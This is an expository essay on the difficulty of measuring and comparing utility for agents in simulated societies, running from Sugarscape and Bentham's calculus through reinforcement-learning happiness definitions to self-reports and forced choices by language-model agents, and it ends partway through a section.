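# The difficulties of measuring utility for artificial agents in simulated worlds

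## What a numerical morality system does in a simulated society

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow rules and the society's behaviour results from their interaction. The programmer writes rules for a single agent, then fills a world with agents that differ in their details. Some designers also want the agents to act well, or want to know whether the society as a whole is doing well. For either purpose they add a morality system, the part of a simulation that scores actions or outcomes as better or worse and may steer agents by the score. The scores are usually based on utility, a number representing how good an outcome is for one agent. That number is hard to produce for one agent, and combining the numbers for many agents is harder still. Philosophers and economists had argued about how to combine them for about two centuries before simulated societies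 existed.

### Sugarscape

Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, is one of the best-known agent-based models. Its world is a grid that wraps around, so an agent walking off the western side reappears on the eastern side. Each cell holds some sugar and some spice, and both grow back at rates that the experimenter sets. Every agent has a metabolism for each resource (the amount it burns per timestep) and a vision (how many cells away it can look and move). At each timestep it moves, gathers and consumes, and an agent without enough sugar or spice to meet its metabolism dies.

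An experimenter can then switch on more features. Kremer-Herman and Gupta's *Replacing Sugarscape* describes an open-source rebuild of the model that includes reproduction, trade, loans with interest, inheritance, tribes, combat between tribes, disease, pollution and seasons. With seasons on, sugar grows back slowly in one half of the world and normally in the other, and after a while the halves swap. Agents with long vision migrate towards the food. Agents with short vision and a low metabolism wait for the sugar to grow back, while those with short vision and a high metabolism scavenge what remains and die most often. The program has no rule for migration. Researchers call such behaviour emergent because it belongs to the group and isn't written into any single agent's rules.

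Each run starts from a seed, a fixed set of starting conditions. Repeating a run with the same seed and settings always produces the same history, but changing the seed can produce a very different one. When Kremer-Herman and Gupta repeated their disease experiment on 20 more random seeds, 18 societies suffered mass death and then recovered, much as the first had, and in the other two everyone died.

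### From happiness scores to a choice

A standard Sugarscape agent greedily takes whichever action immediately yields the most sugar and spice. In *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024) replaced this rule with what they call a decision layer, which scores every action open to an agent and picks the one with the highest score. Their main scoring function follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each action, it adds up the resulting happiness of every agent affected, calculated mainly from the sugar and spice gained or lost.

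A hypothetical example shows how the scoring function can change an agent's choice even when the world and the available moves stay the same. Suppose an agent can move to one of three cells, and its move affects one neighbour. The first cell gives the agent 6 units of sugar and leaves 1 for the neighbour. The second gives it 4 and leaves 5, and the third gives it nothing and leaves 6. The totals are 7, 9 and 6, so a utilitarian agent moves to the second cell. An egoist counts only its own sugar and moves to the first. An altruist, as Kremer-Herman and colleagues define it, counts only the neighbour's sugar and moves to the third.

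Behind the arithmetic lies a chain of numbers. The designer chooses a happiness score, the particular formula or reading that serves as an agent's utility. The scores of different agents then have to go onto a common scale. Each agent may get a moral weight, a number that multiplies its utility to express how much it counts. A social welfare function, meaning a rule that turns all agents' utilities into one ranking or score for the society, combines the results, and the action or policy with the best combined score wins. Where the combining rule is addition, the whole chain fits on one line:

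$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i\big(u_i(a)\big)$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s utility if action $a$ goes ahead, $s_i$ is the rescaling that puts it on the common scale, and $w_i$ is the agent's moral weight. Kremer-Herman and colleagues don't rescale the units of sugar and spice. Their utilitarian agent sets every weight to 1, their egoist sets everyone else's weight to 0, and their altruist sets its own weight to 0. In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (Kremer-Herman and Jiang, 2025), the weights can change because agents adjust their own selfishness to their circumstances.

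A designer can also leave the agents greedy and use the formula only to compare societies after their simulations end. The arithmetic and its weaknesses are the same.

### What arithmetic a utility allows

Whether it makes sense to add utilities depends on the kind of scale they are measured on. An ordinal scale records only rank order. If runners finish first, second and third, an organiser could relabel those places 1, 10 and 500 without losing any information, because the order stays the same. The labels show who finished ahead of whom and who came in the middle, but not whether the gap between first and second was bigger than the gap between second and third. The total of several runners' places would depend on the labels chosen. Modern economists often use "utility" in this ordinal sense. Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, derives the economists' concept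 from the assumptions that an agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, and that its rankings never run in a circle. Those assumptions give the order of outcomes but not the distances between them.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale. Its unit (the size of one step) and zero point are both conventions, and a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, converts one convention into another. For example, Fahrenheit is Celsius times 1.8 plus 32. The conversion preserves comparisons of differences but not ratios. The rises from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 is twice 10, while the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Averages can be compared as long as every reading comes from the same scale.

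Length is measured on a ratio scale. Zero means no length, so we can choose only the unit, and a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Lengths can be added in the ordinary way, and their ratios are meaningful.

Adding the utilities of several agents raises a further problem, because the utilities may be in different units. Suppose one room has a Celsius thermometer and another has a Fahrenheit one, and somebody adds the two readings to find out which day was warmer overall. The readings are 20 and 50 on Monday, for a total of 70, and 13 and 59 on Tuesday, for a total of 72, so Tuesday looks warmer. But 50 and 59 degrees Fahrenheit are 10 and 15 degrees Celsius, so in Celsius the total is 30 for Monday and 28 for Tuesday, and Monday was warmer. Both thermometers were accurate, and the mistake is easy to fix because the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit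 is known. Nobody has produced a conversion between the happiness of two different minds that everyone accepts.

### The old doubt, from Bentham to Robbins

Bentham's calculus, from the late eighteenth century, rates each pleasure or pain under seven headings, including intensity and duration, and totals the results over everyone affected. Bentham also had misgivings about it, some of them severe. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him objecting that one man's happiness will never be another's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) cites a manuscript note contrasting money, which divides into countable parts, with pleasure, which does not. Warke points out that Bentham singled out intensity as the one quantity in the calculus that cannot be expressed precisely.

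Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* discusses an essay that Bentham wrote at the outbreak of the French Revolution. Bentham argued there that one must start by assuming that everyone is capable of the same amount of happiness, because nobody can determine how much the amount differs between individuals. He acknowledged that the assumption might not be exactly true, but thought it would come at least as near the truth as any other general assumption. He had reason to think the true amounts couldn't be determined, since an observer can judge another person's feelings only from their face, gestures and conduct, and from their own account, which Bentham considered even more deceptive.

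The economist William Stanley Jevons treated one person's pleasure as a quantity, but in 1871 he denied that anyone could compare it with another person's. For all we know, he wrote, one mind may be a thousand times as susceptible as another, and "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible". His argument is about units. If someone felt everything a thousand times as strongly as other people do, both the pleasure of eating bread and the pain of working for it would be multiplied by a thousand. The balance between the two would stay the same, so this person would make the same choices as everyone else, and nobody could detect the difference by watching those choices.

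Lionel Robbins pressed the same denial in the 1930s, and according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* most economists came to accept his view that minds are closed to one another. He did not conclude that policy must stop, and his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, set out to show that the dispute had only slight practical implications. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* reports his view that economists could compare people if they assumed that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction in similar circumstances. Bentham had ended up close to this position. Robbins insisted that the assumption came from ethics and that no observation had established it.

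The economist I. M. D. Little pointed out that people compare minds all the time. To call a man habitually miserable is to say that he is more miserable than men usually are, and it would be odd to insist that everyone who knows him might be wrong and he might be the happiest of men. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, accept that people make such comparisons and often come to agree on them, but deny that the agreement is evidence of a true common scale. For example, suppose Ruth's utility from a concert ticket is 15 on her own scale, and Omar's is 10 on his. If both believe that one of Omar's units is worth two of Ruth's, Ruth credits him with 20 against her 15, he credits her with 7.5 against his 10, and they agree that he should have the ticket. If both believe the units are equal, they agree that she should.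 They agree under either exchange rate, so their agreement cannot show which rate is correct. Narens and Luce prove the same for every conversion that preserves order, provided that each person's conversion is the inverse of the other's. Their proof doesn't refute Little's point about everyday life, including our judgments of people we know well, but it does mean that a designer could not get a common scale from simulated agents merely by letting them talk until they agreed.

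### What changes in a simulation

Bentham's observer had to work from faces and gestures, but the designer of a simulated society can print out every variable in every agent, including its sugar and spice, metabolism, age and the state of its immune system. The designer can also start the same society again and change one thing, which no economist can do with a country. Kremer-Herman and colleagues ran each of 500 seeds once under each of four decision rules, so any divergence between runs of the same seed had to come from the rule.

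Errors of observation largely disappear. Errors of prediction remain, because an agent scoring an action has to estimate its consequences in advance, and it may see only part of the grid even when the designer sees all of it. But longer runs and faster computers can reduce these errors.

More precise measurement does not settle how to compare one agent's utility with another's. Suppose one Sugarscape agent burns 1 unit of sugar per timestep and another burns 4, and each receives 8 units. Ignoring spice, the sugar keeps the first agent alive for eight timesteps and the second for two. They gain the same amount of sugar, but the first gains four times as much time alive. Someone who cares most about urgent need might say that the second agent's units mattered more. These figures are exact, and sugar is measured on a ratio scale, but the program does not determine which measure to use. A designer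 could give every agent a "happiness" variable that runs from 0 to 100, and 50 in one agent would then equal 50 in another because the designer had decided so.

Card and Smith (2020) argue in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* that any ethics that judges actions by their outcomes needs a way to value those outcomes. This would be true even for someone who knew exactly how the universe would unfold after each possible action. They regard every such valuation as contested and political. People running a simulated society come unusually close to having this knowledge, but they still need a way to value the outcomes.

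The later sections use one small example to test, at each link of the chain, the claim that a simulation removes most of the uncertainty about each agent's state but contains no variable that settles how much one agent's happiness counts against another's, so the designer has to stipulate those weights. Bentham thought he was guessing at a fact about people that he could not observe, but a designer who has read the whole program has no such hidden fact to guess at, unless some theory of welfare supplies one. The claim could be wrong or too strong. A method of rescaling utilities might set the weights without an arbitrary choice, or every reasonable choice of weights might give the same verdict, in which case having to stipulate them would hardly matter.

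### A village of three agents

A village has three inhabitants, A, B and C, and must adopt one of three policies, X, Y or Z. The designer has already obtained a utility for each agent under each policy:

| Policy | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| Y | 50 | 6 | 5 | 61 |
| Z | 10 | 9 | 7 | 26 |

The simplest morality system adds up each row and picks the policy with the largest total, which is X with 95. By using this sum, the designer treats one unit of A's utility as equal to one unit of B's or C's and gives every agent a weight of 1, though the table contains no evidence for either decision.

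## Choosing a quantity to stand for an agent's happiness

The village table lists a utility of 90 for agent A under policy X but does not define what the 90 measures. If the villagers follow simple rules or learn by trial and error, the designer can read three quantities directly from the program: the resources an agent gains, the reward it learns to accumulate, and the gap between that reward and what the agent expected. These can give different results for the same agent at the same moment. An agent that finds 5 units of sugar where it expected 8 has gained resources but is unhappy by the third measure.

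### Bentham's calculus as a program

People used wealth as a stand-in for happiness long before simulations existed. *Bentham on Mensuration* quotes a manuscript in which Bentham called money an exact and proper measure even of pleasures that money did not cause, and the only measure possible for them. In Sugarscape, Kremer-Herman and colleagues use sugar and spice for the same purpose.

The utilitarian sum described earlier covers only the agents "most affected" by an action, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A strict cut-off would exclude 100 agents who each lose 0.1, even though their combined loss of 10 outweighs a gain of 5 for one agent.

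The difficult step is working out each agent's happiness. Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* rates a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it will come), and he added three further headings for its consequences and for the number of people involved. Kremer-Herman and colleagues turn the seven into this formula:

$$h = cp\,[\,e(i+d) + \gamma\, e_f(i_f + d_f)\,]$$

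| Bentham's variable | Meaning | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the feeling is | $i$ now, $i_f$ in future |
| Duration | How long it lasts | $d$ now, $d_f$ in future |
| Certainty | How likely it is | $c$ |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | $p$ |
| Fecundity | The chance that more of the same kind will follow | Part of the future reward |
| Purity | The chance that the opposite kind will not follow | Part of the future reward |
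| Extent | How many people it affects | $e$ now, $e_f$ in future |

For example, suppose both extents are 1 and an agent is certain to reach a cell immediately, so $c$ and $p$ are also 1. If the cell offers intensity 4 and duration 2 now, and the agent predicts intensity 2 and duration 2 later, the present part is 6 and the future part is 4. Kremer-Herman and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.5, so the future part adds 2 and $h$ is 8. If the agent had only a 50% chance of reaching the cell, $h$ would be 4.

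The formula has no separate symbols for fecundity and purity. Bentham defined both as chances and admitted that neither is strictly a property of the present sensation. Kremer-Herman and colleagues found that an agent usually has to predict the size of a future reward before it can work out the chance, so they put the predicted size directly into the formula.

The discount factor, $\gamma$, can change which action an agent chooses. If one action is worth 6 now and 2 later, and another is worth 4 now and 5 later, the first scores higher when $\gamma$ is 0.5 (7 against 6.5), but the second scores higher when $\gamma$ is 0.9 (8.5 against 7.8). Kremer-Herman and colleagues accept any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and there is nothing about sugar or spice that makes 0.5 the right choice.

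### Adding intensity to duration

The formula adds intensity to duration, and the two have no common unit. Suppose one action gives a pleasure of intensity 5 for 1 timestep, and another gives a pleasure of intensity 3 for 2 timesteps. Addition favours the first by 6 to 5, while multiplication favours the second by 6 to 5. The result of addition also depends on the unit of time. If the designer counts time in quarter-timesteps, the durations become 4 and 8, the sums become 9 and 11, and the second action wins, although the pleasures haven't changed. Multiplication gives 20 and 24, so the second action still wins by the same ratio.

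A designer could remove the units by dividing intensity and duration by their largest possible values before adding them. The choice of largest values would then determine how much intensity a timestep is worth.

Adding intensity and duration works even less well when the agent feels pain. If a designer records pain as a negative intensity and duration as a count of timesteps, a pain of intensity −5 scores −4 when it lasts 1 timestep and −1 when it lasts 4, so the longer pain is scored as less bad. The designer could fix this by making the duration of a pain negative too, but multiplying intensity by duration gives −5 and −20 without that change.

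In Warke's reconstruction, Bentham multiplied the duration of each pleasure or pain by the probability that it would occur, then discounted the result for delay at the going rate of interest. Warke calls this quantity the dose, and multiplies it by the intensity with which a particular person responds. In his example, two friends, Ben and Geri, consider two exhibitions. One, of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, offers 12 units of visual pleasure, 6 of friendship and 8 of pain at impiety. The other, of Ansel Adams's work, offers 6, 6 and 0 units of the same feelings. Ben's intensities are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, so the products add up to 6.8 for Mapplethorpe and 9 for Adams. Geri's are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, which give 7.2 for Mapplethorpe and 6 for Adams.

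But multiplication requires fairly exact intensities, and intensity was the one element that Bentham thought nobody could express precisely. If Geri minded impiety with an intensity of −0.15 instead of 0, her preference for Mapplethorpe would disappear. In an essay on lotteries, which *Bentham on Mensuration* also quotes, Bentham compared the long pleasure of hoping that a ticket will win with the brief regret of finding that it hasn't. He admitted that it was hard to equate something valuable mainly for its intensity with something valuable mainly for its duration, but he could not persuade himself that the regret outweighed the hope.

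### Counting the same agents twice

Extent brings a risk of double counting. For Bentham, it meant the number of people affected. If $e$ is that number, or proportional to it, group size enters the score twice, once in each agent's happiness and again when the procedure sums happiness over all affected agents. If one action gives three agents 4 units each and another gives a single agent 20, the totals are 12 and 20 when each agent is counted once. With an extent of 3 in the formula, each of the three agents contributes 12, so the first action's total becomes 36, which is now the higher score. A designer can avoid this by setting both extents to 1, since the sum already counts every affected agent.

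### What sugar and spice leave out

Even a flawless formula can mislead if the resources it counts are a poor measure of an agent's happiness. The standard greedy agent in Sugarscape adds up its sugar and spice, but it needs both to live. If an agent burns 1 unit of each per timestep and has 20 sugar and no spice, its total is 20, but it will soon die unless it can find or trade for spice. An agent with the same needs and 6 units of each has a total of 12 and can last six timesteps.

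Kremer-Herman and colleagues also track "time to live", the number of timesteps an agent can survive given its stores, metabolism and maximum age, and treat it as a sign of how good the agent's life is. In their experiments, the utilitarian societies had a longer average time to live than the others but a lower average wealth, so a designer who looked only at average wealth would have ranked them last. The wealth average leaves out agents who have died, which makes the harsher societies look better off.

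They admit that their score captures only a fraction of the utility Bentham had in mind. Teaching, for example, earns the teacher money but also has value that the money doesn't represent. They propose a third resource called "nice", which agents would earn by behaving ethically and could trade as goodwill. They hope to use it to compare societies that follow very different ethical theories. But the designer would have to define ethical behaviour before the program could reward it, so a society would score well for matching the designer's ethics. The designer would also need to set an exchange rate between nice and sugar.

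A crude score can still guide agents well. *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2024) tested 100 starting conditions. Every utilitarian society survived, while 62 per cent of the purely selfish ones died out. This supports using the score to guide behaviour in Sugarscape, but it is weak evidence that the score measures happiness. Survival there depends on sugar and spice, so any rule that distributed them sensibly would do well.

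### Reward and its arbitrary zero

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to collect as much reward as it can. The designer writes the rule that produces the reward. Since all of the agent's training aims to increase its total reward, that total looks like a natural candidate for the agent's utility.

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) raises a formal objection to calling reward happiness. Suppose an agent can stay in a place that gives a reward of 3 per timestep or in one that gives 1. It learns to stay in the first, and after ten timesteps it has collected 30. If the designer subtracts 5 from every reward, the two places give −2 and −4. The first is still better by 2, so the agent learns the same behaviour, but after ten timesteps its total is −20. If reward were happiness,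 a designer could turn a happy life into a miserable one by changing a constant that doesn't affect what the agent learns to do. Multiplying every reward by 100 would likewise make the agent a hundred times as happy. In terms of the scales described earlier, the zero point and unit of reward are arbitrary choices by the designer.

The objection depends on every course of action lasting equally long, as it does in the endless interaction that Daswani and Leike study. Agents in Sugarscape die, so their lives can differ in length. If one way of living gives a reward of 3 per timestep for two timesteps and another gives 1 for five, the totals are 6 and 5, and the agent prefers the shorter life. Adding 1 to every reward makes the totals 8 and 10, and the agent then prefers the longer life. A longer life collects the added constant more times, so changing the constant can change the agent's behaviour.

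### Happiness as a surprise

Daswani and Leike looked for a quantity that met four requirements. It should stay the same when a designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. It should depend only on information the agent has. Comparing two agents' scores should show which is happier, and the scores should match experimental data on human happiness. They set aside whether the agent feels anything.

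Their answer uses the agent's estimate of its own future. A learning agent typically keeps an estimate, written $\hat V$, of all the reward it will collect from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Happiness at a given timestep is then

$$r + \gamma \hat V(\text{next}) - \hat V(\text{now})$$

where $r$ is the reward just received. In many learning algorithms this is the error that the agent uses to correct its estimates, and in parts of the mammalian brain the chemical messenger dopamine has a strong connection with it. A positive result means that things have turned out better than the agent expected.

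Daswani and Leike give the example of Mary, an airline passenger who gets a free drink just before the intercom announces that the engines have failed. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. Mary expected a reward of 1 at this moment and a future worth 10 at the next, so her estimate was 1 + 9 = 10. The drink gives her a reward of 2, but the announcement cuts her estimate of the future to 5, so her happiness is 2 + 4.5 − 10 = −3.5. Daswani and Leike split happiness into payout, which is the surprise in the reward (here +1), and good news, which is the change in outlook (here −4.5). If Mary had feared all along that the plane would crash, and had expected a future worth only 5, her estimate would have been 5.5 and her happiness 2 + 4.5 − 5.5 = 1, all of it from the drink.

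The definition partly meets the requirement about rescaling. Suppose the designer doubles every reward and adds 5, and Mary has had time to adjust her estimates. The drink now gives a reward of 9, her old estimate becomes 70 and her new one 60, so her happiness is 9 + 54 − 70 = −7. The added constant has cancelled out but the doubling remains, although before Mary adjusts, the score can take almost any value. Surprise therefore has a meaningful zero, which reward lacks, but its unit is still arbitrary.

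### Why well-informed agents score zero

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, although luck can raise or lower its happiness at any moment. If an agent knows it will receive a reward of 10 at every timestep forever, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its future is always worth 100, so its happiness is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0. An agent that knows it will receive −10 at every timestep forever also has a happiness of zero, because −10 − 90 + 100 = 0.

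Daswani and Leike connect this with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to return to a baseline level of happiness after very good or bad events. Studies of lottery winners and accident victims mostly found such a return. Daswani and Leike concede that their definition does not explain why different people have different baselines. The result is at least plausible as a description of mood, but it is hard to accept as a measure of how well a life is going, because it cannot distinguish an agent used to paradise from one used to torment.

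The score also depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose two agents live in a world with one good action, which gives a reward of 1, and one bad action, which gives a reward of 0. Both take the good action nine times out of ten and the bad one otherwise, to explore. The first agent uses SARSA, which estimates the value of what the agent really does, and the second uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting perfectly. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the first agent's estimate settles at 9 and its average happiness at 0. The second agent behaves identically and receives the same rewards, but its estimate settles at 10 and its happiness is −1 whenever it explores, so its average happiness is −0.1. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent judging itself by the best possible behaviour has an expected happiness of zero or less.

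A designer could go further and make an agent happy by fixing its expectations low. If rewards never fall below zero and the agent's estimate of its future is fixed at −10, every timestep brings a pleasant surprise of at least 1. But the agent would not behave sensibly, because it could not tell good prospects from bad. Pessimism can also make an agent less happy. In one small world that Daswani and Leike describe, the agent must accept a reward of −1 once to reach a place that pays 2 per timestep. A pessimistic agent never tries and stays at zero, while a slightly optimistic one suffers once and then enjoys good surprises until it learns to expect them. Daswani and Leike recommend fixing the learning algorithm first and then asking which environments would make the agent happy.

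### The test against human reports

To test the definition on people, Daswani and Leike used data from a smartphone game with 18,420 players. In each of 30 rounds, a player chose between a sure number of points and an even gamble, and every two or three rounds the player reported how happy they were at that moment. Daswani and Leike dropped 762 players whose answers never varied. For each of the rest, they calculated the correlation $r$ between predicted and reported happiness, where 1 would be a perfect match.

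Daswani and Leike's definition reached an average correlation of 0.56, which rose to 0.60 when they allowed for people's tendency to feel losses more than gains. A discounted running total of the rewards reached 0.59, and the model proposed by the researchers who ran the game reached 0.60. Daswani and Leike call the analysis inconclusive. The game did little to separate rewards from surprises because the two are nearly the same number when the expected reward is close to zero. The average round was worth 5.5 points, while a single round could bring a gain or loss of up to 220. A game that paid a large and predictable amount in every round would separate them better, because the running total would stay high while the surprises shrank.

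Daswani and Leike concede that their measure fails the remaining requirement, comparison between agents. Because the unit is arbitrary, a score of 6 in one agent and 3 in another does not show that the first is happier. Only the sign can be compared, so an observer can say that one agent is happy and another unhappy. As a partial substitute, they suggest that agent A score agent B's experiences using A's own estimates, much as a person might imagine being in someone else's position. Both scores are then in the same unit, but each agent may conclude that the other is happier.

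### Agents with aspirations

If surprise is such an awkward measure of welfare, it may seem odd that people's moods should follow it at all. In *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan looked for an explanation in what relative feelings do for learning. They distinguish the objective reward, which represents what the designer wants done, from the subjective reward, which the agent receives and learns from. Their agents' subjective reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

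$$f = w_1 r + w_2 (r - Q) + w_3 (r - \rho)$$

Here $r$ is the objective reward, $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and $\rho$ is an aspiration level, the standard it compares every reward against. People may take such a standard from their peers or parents, but in these simulations the designer set it.

The agents lived one at a time in a small grid with walls, a food cell that paid 1, and some poison cells that paid −1. Almost everything else paid nothing. For each type of agent, Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that brought in the most objective reward. The average totals over a lifetime were as follows, and they are comparable only within a row because the lifetimes differed:

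| World (7 by 7 cells) | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moved at random after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 timesteps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration-only agents succeed even though their subjective reward is just the objective reward with a constant subtracted and a change of unit. By the argument about constants, this does not alter which behaviour is best. Daswani and Leike rightly call the constant irrelevant to the finished behaviour, but it can matter a great deal while the agent is still learning. The agents begin with an estimate of zero for every action. An agent with an aspiration of 0.9 that steps onto an empty cell receives a subjective reward below zero and lowers its estimate for that cell.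 The cells it has not yet visited then have higher estimates, so it goes to explore them. An agent without an aspiration learns nothing from an empty cell and wanders at random until it finds the food.

Expectations helped most when the food moved. An agent that learns from reward alone learns to value the old food cell very highly and keeps returning to it long after the food has gone. In a simplified world of four cells, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, its estimate of that cell's value approaches 100. For an agent with both expectation and aspiration, the estimate settles near 1 and falls quickly when the food disappears.

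Dubey and colleagues assumed that an agent's momentary happiness equals its subjective reward. By this measure, the agents that gathered the most food were moderately unhappy over their lives. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would receive a subjective reward of 0.1 for standing in an empty cell, and would probably stay there, content, without discovering the food. Very high aspirations made agents miserable and worsened their performance. In a larger 13-by-13 grid, some aspiration-only agents developed a kind of aversion to the food, because each meal sent them back to places they had learned to rate very low. One of them took three steps to reach food right next to it. In a simpler version of that grid, lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through life raised the average total from 132 to 145.

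These results count against using subjective reward as a measure of welfare, even though the agent learns from it. Suppose an agent with an aspiration of 0.95 has settled in the food cell. It scores 1 per timestep by objective reward and 0.05 by subjective reward. By Daswani and Leike's definition it scores 0, since it has learned to expect the food. If the aspiration were 1.2, the subjective reward would be −0.2, though an agent that had found the food should still stay, because an empty cell would give it −1.2. The designer chose the aspiration to speed up learning, and would have no reason to think that it also measured how well the agent was doing.

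### The village under each measure

Suppose the numbers in the village table are the rewards that each agent receives at every timestep, and that the village has lived under policy Y long enough for everyone to know what to expect. If it switches to X, A's reward at the first timestep is 40 higher than expected, B's is 4 lower and C's is 2 lower. The agents have not yet revised their estimates of the future, so these differences are also their happiness scores by Daswani and Leike's definition. The measures then give these totals for the village:

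| Policy | Reward | Reward after subtracting 50 from each agent's | Surprise just after leaving Y | Surprise once everyone has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | −55 | 34 | 0 |
| Y | 61 | −89 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 26 | −124 | −35 | 0 |

Subtracting 50 from each score makes all three policies look bad, but X still leads Y by 34, so the designer's choice stays the same. The villagers' initial surprise gives the same ranking because it measures each policy's distance from Y. These differences fade as the villagers adapt, so a designer who measured surprise after that would have no basis for choosing between the policies.

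Adding up the surprises along the way doesn't fix the measure, because the total depends on how fast each agent learns. Suppose A's estimate moves by a tenth of each surprise. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, its estimate climbs from 500 to 900 after the switch to X, and the surprises add up to 4,000. If its estimate moved by half of each surprise, they would add up to only 800. A would receive the same rewards in both cases, but would seem to gain five times as much happiness as the slower learner. A designer who summed the surprises across the village would unintentionally give slow learners extra weight.

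## Measuring utility in agents built on language models

In many recent simulated societies, the agents' decisions come from a large language model. The simulation describes an agent's surroundings in words, and the model writes what the agent says or does next. The model usually stays fixed during the run, so the agent doesn't collect reward or update an estimate of its future. A designer therefore cannot use total reward or Daswani and Leike's surprise score to measure the agent's utility.

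*TerraLingua* (2026) describes one such society. Its agents have limited lifespans and individual personality traits, and they live on a grid with scarce resources. They gather and exchange energy, talk, reproduce, and write texts that outlast them. A happiness score based on energy, like the one Kremer-Herman and colleagues base on sugar, would leave out most of what happens there, including the cooperative norms and attempts at government that the researchers observed. Some earlier societies of language-model agents had no scarce resource to count.

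A designer can also try to measure the agent's utility by asking it how it feels, by offering it many pairs of outcomes and fitting utilities to its choices, or by watching what it does, such as whether it ends a conversation when it can.

### Asking an agent how it feels

Researchers can get a self-report by asking an agent one question, such as how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with the activity inside eight models. They told each model to answer neutral questions as a happy speaker and then as a sad one. The difference in average internal activity between the two sets of answers gave them a probe, a direction along which they could measure how "happy" later responses were. They made similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity, then ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and asked for ratings at every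 turn.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even in the combinations of model and feeling where the two reliably rose and fell together, the probe explained an average of only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Just after the question, the corresponding figure was 13.6 per cent. Asking the question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. Over the ten turns, the happiness ratings rose on average while the happiness probe's reading fell. Larger models did no better, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

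When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, its rating usually moved as expected, so the models use the information the probe detects when producing a rating. But asking the question changes the model's state, and the rating mostly reflects that changed state. If a designer interrupted villager A to ask how the harvest felt, the answer would mostly measure A's state during the interview.

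The format of the question also affects the measurement. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the feeling grows in proportion to the sum raised to a power, $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the feeling. When each sum came in a separate prompt, $\rho$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 across the nine models trained as assistants, so even small sums often drew near-maximal ratings. When two of these models rated all the sums in one list, $\rho$ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

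This makes a large difference when a designer adds up the ratings. Suppose a policy can give £12 to one agent or £1 to each of twelve. If $\rho$ is 0.2, close to the value from the same two models' answers to separate questions, £12 is rated only 1.6 times as good as £1, and sharing the money multiplies the total by more than seven. If $\rho$ is 0.95, £12 is rated 10.6 times as good, and sharing raises the total by only 13 per cent. The same model's ratings would therefore support strong redistribution or almost none, depending on whether the designer asked about each sum separately.

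Most of the models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses when the sums came separately. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −26. If two villagers answered like this, handing £10 from one to the other would add 24 to the village's total, and handing it back would add another 24, so the total could keep rising without anyone becoming richer.

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure sum and an even gamble. In these choices, the asymmetry between gains and losses largely disappeared, and the models' ratings did not reliably explain the choices better than the amounts of money did. Marks and Vollberg add that the ratings are not evidence that models feel anything. The more immediate problem for a designer is that the ratings and the choices would give the same agent different utilities.

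### Turning choices into numbers

A forced choice needs no rating scale. The designer offers the agent two outcomes, requires it to answer with the label of one, and repeats the question many times.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each possible token it computes a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. If only the labels for policies X and Y are possible answers, the probability of X is

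$$P(X) = \frac{e^{u_X/\tau}}{e^{u_X/\tau} + e^{u_Y/\tau}}$$

where $u_X$ and $u_Y$ are the logits and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is exactly equivalent to a random-utility model. Economists have long used such models for human choices. Each option has a fixed utility, chance adds some noise to it, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. A designer who cannot see the logits can work backwards from the choices, because the formula rearranges to

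$$u_X - u_Y = \tau \ln\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)}$$

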